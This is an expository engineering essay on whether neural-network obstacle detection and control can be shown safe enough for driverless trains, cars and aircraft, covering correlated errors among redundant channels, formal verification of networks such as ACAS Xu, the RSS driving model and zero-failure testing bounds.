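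Software engineers faced this question long before neural networks were common. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run in parallel, and a voter takes the majority answer. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently, using 27 versions written to the same requirements. Each version went through a million tests, according to Ganssle, editor of The Embedded Muse, and many failed in the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the independence model at the 99 per cent confidence level.

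Knight and Leveson limited this conclusion to the one problem their programmers had solved, but it still provoked a dispute. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they accused some proponents of N-version programming of misdescribing their work. Later evidence supports their conclusion. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) calls non-independent failure a robust result, replicated in experiments sponsored by NASA, the nuclear industry and others. It still recommends diversity as a sound design principle. Two different channels can be much safer than one, even if they are less safe than multiplying their error rates would suggest.

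Separately built channels can fail together even if they share no code or training data, because some inputs are hard for all of them. Suppose one obstacle in twenty is hard to see, and each channel misses 61 per cent of the hard obstacles and 1 per cent of the rest. Its average miss rate is still 4 per cent. If the six channels err independently on any given obstacle, all six miss a hard one with probability 0.61⁶, or about 5 per cent. With two demands a day, the hazard rate is about 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, some 2,000 times the target. A calculation that used only the average miss rate and assumed full independence would give 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

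Measurements on neural networks also show shared errors. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) examined computer vision networks and concluded that engineers cannot assume the networks err independently, even when they use different sources of data. According to the paper, the findings do not directly apply to sensors as physically different as camera, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found strongly correlated errors between two neural networks working on the same data. The correlations were less widespread among its image classifiers than among its language models.

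More evidence comes from language models, which are easier to compare in large numbers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on one set of questions and 60 per cent on another. Both rates were at least about double what chance would give. Accurate models agreed on their errors more than weak ones did, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. If detectors follow it too, better training would lower each channel's error rate but increase the proportion of errors that the channels share.

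*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. The train's voter follows a safer rule, because any one channel can raise the alarm. Under that rule the 15 models would do much better, since at least one was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. But their errors were far from independent. All 15 were wrong on about one question in 62, whereas 15 independent models that were each wrong half the time would all be wrong on about one in 33,000.

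The figures for language models do not transfer to a camera on a train, so Gleirscher and colleagues would need measurements on their own detectors. Engineers are still working out what to measure. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes two new metrics for the combined reliability of several object detectors.

### Testing for independence

Gleirscher and colleagues support their assumption that the channels are independent by pointing out that they have separate cameras, processors, wiring and power supplies. They also expect the equipment to detect weather that blinds all the cameras, because fog produces a series of identical images without shapes, and snow looks like random noise. The train would then make an emergency stop.

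Two channels might still judge images in a similar way. In the proposed test, engineers run both channels on the same images and use an existing technique to map which pixels were essential to each channel's classification. They then apply a chi-squared test, a standard check for whether two variables are related, to the maps. If the maps are related, engineers retrain the network on other data or change its structure.

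The test has serious weaknesses. It compares the reasons for classifications, but the calculation requires the channels to miss obstacles independently. Two channels might recognise cars from different features, one from the wheels and the other from the radiator grille, yet both might miss a car when thin fog hides all its features. Conversely, two good detectors should both find their essential pixels on the obstacle, so their maps may well be related even if their misses are independent.

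Failing to detect a relationship also does not prove that there is none. In the freight example, engineers would have to show that the modules share fewer than one miss in 1,300. For 95 per cent confidence, they would need about 4,000 obstacles that one module missed, none of which both of the other modules also missed. A module misses one obstacle in 625, so this would take about 2.5 million obstacles, all independent examples of what trains meet in service. If each train met two a day, a fleet of 1,000 would need more than three years to meet that many. Engineers could use recorded or staged obstacles instead, but they would have to show that the collection was representative. The paper proposes sampling obstacles until no new class appears, which addresses gaps in a channel's training more than errors shared between channels.

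*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* reaches a similar conclusion about conventional software. Butler and Finelli found that experiments could not justify assuming that software versions fail independently at the reliability life-critical systems need, and that subjective arguments were too weak to replace experiments. The European railway signalling standard EN 50129 is cautious for a related reason and, as Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge, gives credit for redundancy only against random hardware faults. Redundancy protects against those faults because two processors rarely fail at the same moment by coincidence. It does not help when neither of two networks has learned to recognise a fallen horse, because both will miss it.

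### The same calculation for a city street

A city car meets pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles almost continuously. Suppose it carries the same three modules and faces one demand per second, or 3,600 per hour, which is 43,200 times the freight train's demand rate. Real cars need more detailed output than "obstacle" or "no obstacle", so the comparison below shows only the effect of the higher demand rate.

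| | Freight train, 2 demands a day | City car, 1 demand a second (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate if all channels are independent | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour |
| Hazard rate if all modules share 1% of one module's misses | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour | 0.058 per hour, or one every 17 hours |
| Largest share of misses that meets 10⁻⁷ per hour | About 1 in 1,300 | None with these channels; about 1 in 60 million even if shared misses were the only risk |
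| How often modules disagree about a real obstacle | Once in about 2,500 hours | About 17 times an hour |

If the channels were independent, a modest improvement in each channel's miss rate, from 4 to about 1.7 per cent, would let the car meet the target despite the extra demand. Independence was already a strong assumption in the narrower domain, however, and with shared misses in the wider one, the car would need a degree of independence that engineers could not realistically measure.

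The freight train's safety also depends on braking whenever the modules disagree. This is acceptable because the interlocking keeps the next train out of the block, so a false alarm usually only delays the train. A car has no reserved space behind it, and a driver following too closely may hit it if it brakes without a visible reason. At 17 disagreements an hour, a car would brake this way every three or four minutes, not counting stops for nonexistent obstacles.

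Even a train cannot brake for everything it detects. Any of the six channels can stop it, so if each gave one false alarm in 100 hours, the train would stop unnecessarily about every 17 hours. People who are near the track but not in danger are a harder problem. In *Beyond object identification*, Müller and Schmidt (2024) showed images to 33 train drivers and asked them to judge the risk of collision. The drivers reasoned about what people were doing and thinking as well as what was visible. A passenger waiting on a platform and one about to step off it belong to the same object class, and emergency braking for both would make the railway very inefficient. Telling them apart is much closer to the problem of a driverless car in a city.

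### Using a map to check the network

Another approach is to put conventional checks around a neural network. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues, 2024) tests two such checks on a simulated train in a shunting yard, where staff rearrange wagons into new trains. The train had to obey signals that the network recognised in real video images.

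The first check was a safety shield, a set of rules in a formal model that blocks unsafe actions. Using a map of every signal in the yard, it ignored signals reported anywhere else and stopped the train if the network detected no signal where the map showed one. The other check, certified control, was a small conventional program that looked for expected features, such as contours, in the part of the image the network had identified as a signal. It rejected the detection if they were missing.

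Gruteser and colleagues ran 500 simulations in each setting:

| Checks in use | Runs without a dangerous situation | Distance travelled (model units) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | 6.4 |
| Certified control | 63.2% | 221.2 |
| Safety shield | 82.8% | 247.8 |
| Both | 63.0% | 216.8 |

The perfect score without any checks is misleading because the network falsely detected a stop signal near the start of every run, so the train hardly moved. Certified control eliminated these false detections but also rejected many correct ones, which can let the train run past a real stop signal.

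This also explains why both checks together performed worse than the shield alone. Sometimes the network correctly detected a proceed signal, which met the shield's condition, and the signal then changed back to stop. If certified control rejected the detection of the stop signal, the shield no longer intervened and the train could run past it. When the researchers stopped applying certified control to stop signals, the share of safe runs with both checks rose to 80.4 per cent. With 500 runs per setting, that is statistically indistinguishable from the 82.8 per cent for the shield alone.

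These percentages are not accident rates for a real railway. The simulator chose images at random to match the train's position, and it changed the yard, for instance by switching a signal, in about a quarter of its steps. The network also performed poorly. With the shield alone, it made 20,611 false detections and 9,155 correct ones. But the comparison shows that adding a second safety check can make a system less safe.

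The shield worked as well as it did because the railway controls where signals stand and can map them. If the network finds no signal in the camera image where the map lists one, that is evidence of a perception failure. No map can list where a trespasser will be, so the same check cannot detect a missed trespasser.

### The safe.trAIn safety argument

The German research project safe.trAIn set out to build a safety argument for obstacle detection on a driverless regional train. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023) describes the project's development process and says that assuring a driverless train on unrestricted track is "still unsolved in general". *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) presents a method from the project for building part of the safety argument.

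They start with known weaknesses of machine learning, divide each into narrower goals, and turn every goal into a requirement that is either met or not. Their example is a network that marks which pixels in an image belong to the track, so that the train can tell whether an obstacle is on its own line. For three weaknesses, the requirements include the following:

- *Inaccurate labels.* People check a set share of the labels by hand. Engineers also train one copy of the network on accurate labels and another on deliberately altered ones, and the difference in performance must stay below a limit.
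- *Synthetic images.* The network must perform about equally well on real and simulated images. Its internal activity must also be similar on both, in case it reaches equal scores in different ways.
- *Lack of robustness.* Performance must stay above a limit for each difficult condition in the ODD, such as poor lighting or droplets on the lens, and engineers must search for conditions that are not on the list.

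Schnitzer and colleagues leave the numerical limits for a team of safety, machine-learning and railway experts to set, and do not claim that these measures would be sufficient evidence. The measures are hard to connect to a hazard rate. Their performance score is the number of pixels that both the network and the correct label mark as track, divided by the number that either marks. If the label has 100 track pixels and the network finds 90 of them but adds 10 wrong ones, the score is 90/110, or 0.82. Distant track covers very few pixels, so a network could miss it exactly where the train needs to look for obstacles and still score well. No limit on the average score can replace the 0.04 in the freight calculation, let alone show how many errors two networks share.

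The argument also relies on judgements about what to leave out. Schnitzer and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks on the network because, according to the project's risk analysis, their likelihood is negligible. Haxthausen and colleagues say designers must account for attacks, such as somebody shining a light on a signal that is switched off.

Continual updates also add validation work. Météor's proved software went years without a corrected version, but Zeller and colleagues expect to keep updating a learned component, because training data cannot cover every case and conditions on the line change. In their process, each new version goes through simulation, tests with real hardware, and field trials, where the network first runs in "shadow mode", collecting data without controlling the train. An independent assessor then reviews the safety case before release. Each retraining could also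 change which obstacles the network misses, so engineers would have to repeat any measurement of errors it shares with other channels.

### Very small domains in a shunting yard

Engineers can also shrink the domain until they can test it systematically. *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (Schäfer and Cichon, 2025) divides an ODD into "micro-ODDs". The paper's micro-ODD covers a locomotive moving from one named track to another in the Munich North shunting yard, in clear weather between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m., with no wagons to couple.

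Cubes stood in for the endless list of possible obstacles. The smallest had edges of half a metre, the size of the smallest object the train must recognise, and the largest had edges of three metres, roughly the size of a freight wagon. The software under test grouped nearby lidar points into clusters and checked whether any cluster overlapped the space the train would pass through, without trying to identify the objects. Eight variations of the route and obstacle position, each with seven settings from no cube to the largest, made 56 simulated runs.

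The software detected small cubes with few problems, but detection became intermittent as the edge length approached two metres. The software missed the largest cubes because its default settings did not group their points into an object. A tester who assumed that software able to detect a small box could also detect a wagon would not have found this failure.

The map and the control software also had faults. The map described 1.5 kilometres of route with only 27 points, so the locomotive stopped for objects beside its path. If the points were evenly spaced, a straight line between neighbouring points would stray up to 1.4 metres from the track on a curve with a radius of 300 metres. The locomotive also failed to stop at its destination when the track was clear, because nobody had programmed it to do so.

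The test needed few resources to find serious faults, and its domain was so small that the engineers could describe nearly all of it. Its weakness is that results with cubes may not apply to real obstacles. A cube represents size and position, but a person lying between the rails has a different shape, and a dark or wet surface may return fewer laser pulses. Each new weather condition or route also requires another set of tests, although a railway has a finite number of routes.

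### Driverless ore trains

Driverless trains already run outside enclosed metros. Haxthausen and colleagues report that the mining company Rio Tinto has operated them since 2019, after about ten years of work, on a network of about 1,500 kilometres that carries iron ore in Western Australia. They contrast this with trials by the French railway SNCF, in which a driver supervised a train travelling at no more than 25 km/h. In their view, the difficulty is reproducing the ore railway's performance on crowded lines that pass through towns and countryside.

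Years of service on an ore line are evidence about that line, but they are weak evidence about obstacle detection unless someone also records how often the train met an obstacle and how it responded. A remote line may be safer mainly because fewer people and vehicles reach it. In the freight calculation, the frequency of obstacles matters as much as the quality of the detector, because the hazard rate is proportional to how often the train encounters one. A train that encountered an obstacle once a week instead of twice a day would meet the target of 10⁻⁷ per hour even if its three modules shared 1 per cent of their misses. Fences, and bridges in place of level crossings, could reduce encounters in the same way on a busier line.

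## Can a neural network be proved safe over its whole domain?

The safety estimates for driverless trains depend on how often a neural network misses an obstacle. Engineers would not need to estimate this rate if they could prove that the network never makes a dangerous mistake in its domain. They have such proofs for metro software written with the B method, but a trained network's behaviour follows from arithmetic on thousands or millions of learned numbers, not from written rules that engineers can reason about.

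A neural network's arithmetic is simple enough for a computer to analyse, and researchers can now prove useful statements about networks with a few numerical inputs. Proofs about camera images are much weaker, largely because nobody can write down the set of images they should cover.

### An aircraft system with five inputs

One of the most popular test cases is ACAS Xu, which tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its standard design looks up the advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which is too large for older aircraft computers, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020). Replacing the table with neural networks reduces the memory needed to about 3 MB.

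The early prototype has 45 small networks with 300 neurons each. The system chooses a network based on its previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network receives the same five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The advice is to carry on, or to turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.

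*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) lists the ranges that make up the domain. The intruder can be up to 60,760 feet (18.5 km) away, in any direction and on any heading. The aircraft itself flies at 100 to 1,200 feet per second, and the intruder at up to 1,200. With only these five dimensions, the domain is small enough for a program to search completely.

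### How a verifier reaches a verdict

A neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The ACAS Xu networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is therefore either "on" and outputs the sum, or "off" and outputs zero. Once a verifier fixes every neuron as on or off, the network becomes a linear formula, and finding its largest value is easy.

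Consider a network with one input x, between 0 and 4, and two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x − 1)

h₂ = max(0, 3 − x)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the output y must never exceed 4. A verifier could prove this as follows:

- Neither neuron can exceed 3, so y cannot exceed 6. This bound is too loose, because the two neurons never reach 3 at the same x.
- The verifier splits the problem on h₁. If h₁ is off, x is at most 1 and y equals h₂, which is at most 3. That settles this branch, so the verifier prunes it and splits it no further.
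- If h₁ is on, x lies between 1 and 4. Now h₁ is at most 3 and h₂ at most 2, which gives a bound of 5. This is still too loose.
- The verifier splits the remaining branch on h₂. If h₂ is on, y = (x − 1) + (3 − x) = 2. If it is off, y = x − 1, which is at most 3.

In every branch, y stays below 4, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many values of x. If the limit were 2.5, the search would find a counterexample at x = 4, where y = 3.

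Each neuron can be on or off, so 300 neurons have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible combinations. Verifiers do not have to check each one because many neurons stay on or off throughout a small region, and one tight bound can settle an enormous number of combinations at once. *Reluplex* (2017), by Katz, Barrett and colleagues, applied this idea to ACAS Xu by considering a neuron's on and off cases separately only when necessary. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

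Progress since then has been rapid. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools each solved all 186 ACAS Xu cases, with a limit of 116 seconds per case. A case is one property checked on one network or region, and a tool solves it by proving the property or finding a counterexample. The tools proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47.

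Across the competition's main track, the winning tool solved 3,164 of 3,373 cases, or 94 per cent. Its results varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Inputs | Learned parameters | Average time limit per case | Cases solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Small photographs, vision transformer | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
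| Traffic signs | 2,700–12,000 | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| Large photographs (VGG-16) | 150,528 | 138 million | 1,200 s | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its cases change only one pixel. Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, are harder to bound because they multiply varying quantities together. The transformer benchmark also excludes cases that simple methods could prove. The 94 per cent is therefore a score on selected problems, and the tools may be able to settle a quite different share of practical safety questions.

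Verifiers contain bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer and another tool gave 955. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so an output very close to a limit might cross it in practice. Ladner and colleagues want tools eventually to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Without such proofs, a safety case would have to argue that the verifier itself is reliable.

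### A proved network and a safe flight

A typical ACAS Xu property requires the network to advise a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. This is an open-loop property, which means it concerns a single answer from the network. Proving it does not rule out a collision, because the turn might come too late or the next advice might reverse it. To rule out collisions, engineers need a closed-loop proof, which also covers how the aircraft moves and what the network advises from each new position.

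Bak and Tran attempted such a proof under generous assumptions. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft obeyed every instruction at once, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. To make the search finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network. They started from a collision, defined as two aircraft at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart, and worked backwards one second at a time. At each step they ran the network on the possible earlier states and kept those where its advice would have led towards the collision. If a chain of these states went back to an aircraft beyond the system's range, they had found a complete path from a normal start to a collision. If every chain ended before reaching that range, the rounded system was safe.

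The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the encounters on the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one encounter the aircraft was already moving out of the way of a faster intruder behind it, and the system steered it back into the intruder's path.

Bak and Tran obtained a proof when they limited the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. It took about 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. But these speeds are roughly 1,100 to 1,300 km/h, around the speed of sound near the ground, so the proof excludes most of the conditions in which an unmanned aircraft would fly. The method also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,200 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between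 checks. Bak and Tran say they could extend the analysis to continuous time.

The failed proof was more informative than random testing. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters. They found about 17 collisions per batch, or one in 88,000 encounters, when both aircraft were at the same altitude, and one in about 21 million when the aircraft were converging vertically. In this second group, the aircraft carrying the system never flew faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision in which that aircraft flew at 964. The intruder's speed had no such limit.

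Verification has been more successful for simpler systems. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) verified closed-loop safety for two notional systems. Bak and Tran report that an earlier proof for a simplified relative of ACAS Xu took 227 hours of processor time, even though it fixed the speeds of both aircraft. Their method proved the larger networks safe at the same two speeds in about a minute, again with rounding.

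A proof over every listed input can also miss a condition that nobody listed. A turning intruder falls within all five input ranges, because rate of turn is not one of the inputs, but it breaks the assumption of straight flight. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) call such inputs "novelty" data. They lie inside the domain as written, but would lie outside it if its description included a missing parameter.

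### Keeping part of the lookup table

If a verifier can prove a network correct in most of its domain, engineers can use another method in the rest. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) proposed this for ACAS Xu in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. Their hybrid design uses neural networks where a verifier can show that the advice agrees acceptably with the original table, and uses the relevant pieces of the table elsewhere.

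The aircraft can switch reliably because the five inputs always determine which region it is in. However, it needs memory for the parts of the table where proof failed as well as for the networks. If proof failed in 5 per cent of a 2 GB table, for example, the aircraft would have to carry about 100 MB of table alongside 3 MB of networks, which is still about 95 per cent less than the full table.

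The design guarantees only that the system is about as good as the table. If the table gives bad advice in some encounter, a network that agrees with it does too. Engineers would still need a closed-loop argument, but it could build on the evidence they already have for the table.

A driverless car has no equivalent fallback. Engineers trained a network because nobody has a table of correct answers for camera images.

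### When the input is an image

Verification becomes harder to compute as the number of inputs grows. If a verifier divides the range of each input into ten parts, five inputs give 100,000 cells, and a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels gives 10¹²⁸. Modern tools avoid such a grid by bounding large regions together, but they still work with small images. The object-detection task in VNN-COMP used colour images of 52 by 52 pixels and a cut-down version of a standard detector. The winner proved 66 of the 72 cases. An image from the 1,920 by 1,080 camera described earlier has about 770 times as many numbers as one of those images.

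Perception networks lack a formal specification to verify against, and faster computers would not supply one. For ACAS Xu, "the intruder is ahead" can be written as a range of angles, but nobody can write "there is a pedestrian ahead" as a condition on pixel values. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) had the same problem with an aircraft's camera in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, because they would have had to define every pixel array that looks like a runway.

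Researchers usually prove local robustness instead. They take an image whose correct label they know and let every pixel value change by up to a small amount, ε. The verifier checks whether the network's answer stays the same for every image in this range. With ε = 1/255, each colour value may move up or down by at most one of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest.

A robust network can still be dangerous. For example, a network that answered "no pedestrian" to every image would be perfectly robust. Proving robustness around a correctly labelled image is more useful, but the proof covers only that image and others very close to it, so it may not cover an image of the next pedestrian.

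The changes that matter on a road are also much larger than ε. If a white road marking moves sideways by one pixel, a value at its edge might change from 250 to 60, or 190 steps, while the radius in robustness proofs is often between one and eight. Katz and colleagues note that tests with pixel noise leave out changes in lighting and skid marks on the runway.

One VNN-COMP task, MetaRoom, covers camera movement, and the winner solved 99 of its 100 cases. But the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. A car at 50 km/h with a camera taking ten images a second travels 1.4 metres between images, about 140,000 times as far.

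Larger neighbourhoods also reduce accuracy. Ladner and colleagues include networks trained to be easy to verify, which sort small photographs into ten classes. One network classified 83.5 per cent of test images correctly, and for 66.0 per cent its answer was both correct and provably stable under changes of up to two steps. For a network of the same type trained for changes of up to eight steps, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

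Robustness proofs can rule out sudden changes in a network's output caused by slight sensor noise, and a counterexample shows engineers a real weakness. The proofs are evidence for one part of a safety case, but they cannot replace a specification of what a pedestrian looks like.

### Replacing the camera with a generative model

Another approach models the camera instead of working with pixels. Katz and colleagues studied a neural network that keeps an aircraft on the runway while it taxis at 5 metres per second. The network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A simple formula turns the two estimates into a steering angle.

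The researchers trained a second network, the generator, to produce the image the camera would capture. Its inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading, and two extra numbers that represent other variation, such as which part of a centreline dash is visible. They then joined the networks by feeding the generator's image into the controller. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels, and existing closed-loop methods can analyse it.

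This proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves to an area near the centre within a few seconds. Katz and colleagues say the main limitation is that the guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce.

The generator learned from 10,000 flight-simulator images of one 200-metre stretch of runway. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the researchers made the problem tractable by reducing each image from 200 by 360 pixels in colour to 8 by 16 in greyscale, which cut it from 216,000 numbers to 128. They also replaced the original generator with a smaller network that imitated it. The property they proved was modest too. Boeing required a similar system, TaxiNet, to keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*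 (2020). An aircraft can stray much further than that without leaving the runway.

More recent work has improved both the camera model and the proof. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) trains a generator whose extra inputs are physical quantities, such as lighting, so a guarantee can cover a stated range of lighting instead of a range of numbers with no clear meaning. The model reproduced new simulated images more accurately than earlier generators with up to 130 times as many parameters.

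The researchers tested their verification method on emergency braking. With an existing greyscale generator, it resolved every starting condition, whereas the best earlier verifier had left 38 per cent unresolved. With their own camera model, it resolved more than 80 per cent on a colour version that nobody had verified before. "Resolved" includes conditions where the method found a failure, so these figures are not the share of conditions proved safe.

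Physical inputs make the assumptions easier to inspect, but the proof does not cover conditions that no input represents, such as water on the lens. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee holds for the real system only to the extent that the camera model is accurate.

Engineers could try to close this gap with a margin. Suppose every real image differed from some generated image of the same situation by at most ε per pixel. A proof that covered all changes up to ε per pixel to the generated images would then also cover the real ones. As a step toward this, Katz and colleagues measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator could produce. But these distances describe only the images they had collected. Engineers would need data from the real domain to support the prediction that every future image will also be close enough. A simulated runway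 at one airport provides little such data, and a city would require far more.

### Proving the planner and assuming perception

Engineers of self-driving cars can instead leave perception out of the proof, as the railway kernel in the previous section does by taking its obstacle reports as given. The best-known proposal is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye introduced in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS turns rules of careful driving into formulas: a car must keep a safe distance, not cut in recklessly, not insist on its right of way, and slow down where its view is blocked. It must also avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

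The safe distance behind another car depends on six quantities. Let v be the car's own speed and u the speed of the car in front. During its response time T, the car may still accelerate at up to A. After that, it brakes at b or harder, while the car in front brakes at no more than B. The minimum distance is:

d = vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with T = 0.5 seconds, A = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres while responding and reaches 21 metres per second, then needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The car in front needs 25 metres, so the safe distance is about 40.4 metres.

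With u = 0, this is the metro's stopping condition. The proof also works the same way. If the car starts at a safe distance and brakes whenever the gap becomes too short, it never runs into the car ahead. But the end of a metro train's authority stays where the signalling put it, while the term u²/(2B) depends on an assumption about another driver. If the car in front hits a fallen load and stops instantly, the safe distance would have been 65.4 metres. A car following at 40.4 metres and braking as gently as the formula allows would hit it at about 51 km/h.

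Defenders of RSS reply that no car can be safe regardless of what other people do. A car surrounded by motorway traffic cannot escape if the car beside it suddenly swerves into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore promise that the automated car will not cause an accident, rather than that it will never be in one. This is a reasonable standard for assigning blame, but a regulator cannot use it to work out how many people will be hurt. If human drivers regularly break RSS's assumptions, a fleet of automated cars could still be in many crashes without causing them.

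Choosing the numbers is also difficult. On an icy road where the car could guarantee only 2 m/s² of braking, the safe distance in the example would rise to 95.5 metres, and on a busy road other drivers would keep moving into the gap. The same conflict arises beside parked vans. If a child might step out ten metres ahead, a car with the same response time and 4 m/s² of braking can stop in time only if it is going no faster than about 26 km/h. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) argue that allowing for the worst variations in road and vehicle can make RSS too restrictive, and that safety cannot be guaranteed in some situations.

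Supporters answer that human drivers make the same assumptions without stating them, while RSS states them openly so that they can be debated publicly. The IEEE 2846 standard (2022) takes up this idea by listing the kinds of assumption a safety model should make about other road users, but it does not set their values. A model with explicit assumptions has an advantage over a learned planner whose margins nobody can inspect, even if no choice of values makes those assumptions always true.

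Even a correct formula gives the wrong distance if perception supplies the wrong inputs. If the car in front is travelling at 15 metres per second and perception reports 20, the calculated distance is 11 metres too short. Engineers can add a margin for errors of known size, but not for a car or pedestrian that perception misses altogether, because the planner then has no distance to correct.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise this and propose redundant perception systems that use different sensors. Two independent systems that each make one dangerous error in about 32,000 hours would both fail together only once in a billion hours. The proposal doesn't require perfect independence, but it limits how much more often the systems may fail together than independent ones would. If they shared just 1 per cent of their errors, they would fail together about once in 3.2 million hours, or about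 316 times as often as independent systems. Engineers could test each system's own error rate on the road with a fleet of ordinary size, but showing that shared errors are rare enough is difficult for the same reason as it was with the freight train's modules.

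## How much failure-free operation would be enough evidence?

If nobody can prove how rarely a perception system makes dangerous mistakes, engineers can try to measure it. They run the system, count its dangerous failures, and work out what failure rate the record supports. The best possible record has no failures, but even that is weak evidence if the record is short. For example, a week without a dangerous failure does little to show that a system has fewer than one every thousand years.

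### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system fails dangerously at a constant rate of r per hour, and what happens in one hour doesn't affect the next. The probability of n hours without a failure is:

P(no failures in n hours) = e^(−rn)

Engineers want a test long enough that an unsafe system would probably fail it. For 95 per cent confidence, they choose n so that a system with rate r would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing:

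e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

To show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 hours, testers need about 3,000 hours of operation without a failure. If one failure occurs, they need about 4,700 hours in total, and if two occur, about 6,300.

A system that passes a test at 95 per cent confidence can still have more than a 5 per cent chance of being unsafe. Suppose 90 of every 100 systems tested had exactly the unacceptable failure rate and the other ten never failed. Each unsafe system would have a 5 per cent chance of passing, so four or five would pass alongside the ten safe ones, and nearly a third of the systems that passed would be unsafe.

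For 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the strict end of SIL 4, the bound requires 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 340 years. The freight train's target of 10⁻⁷ missed obstacles per hour requires about 3,400 years, or 34 years for a fleet of 100 trains running continuously.

A narrow domain does not shorten these times. Over the nearly nine years that line 14's software went without a correction, one computer running continuously would accumulate about 79,000 hours. That supports a failure rate of 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is too high even for SIL 1. A hundred such computers would together accumulate enough hours to support SIL 2. The case for SIL 4 on a metro therefore has to rest on the proofs and the enforced conditions, with years of good service as supporting evidence.

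### Road deaths

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to American roads. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of human driving, so automated cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

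The figure has barely changed since. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates a rate of 1.10 for 2025 (Truck News, *US traffic deaths decline again in 2025*, 2026), which gives 272 million miles. Its estimate for the first half of 2026 is 1.02 (Potter, *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*), which gives 294 million. The rate for all of 2026 will probably be a little higher, because the 2025 rate was also lower in the first half, at 1.05, than over the full year.

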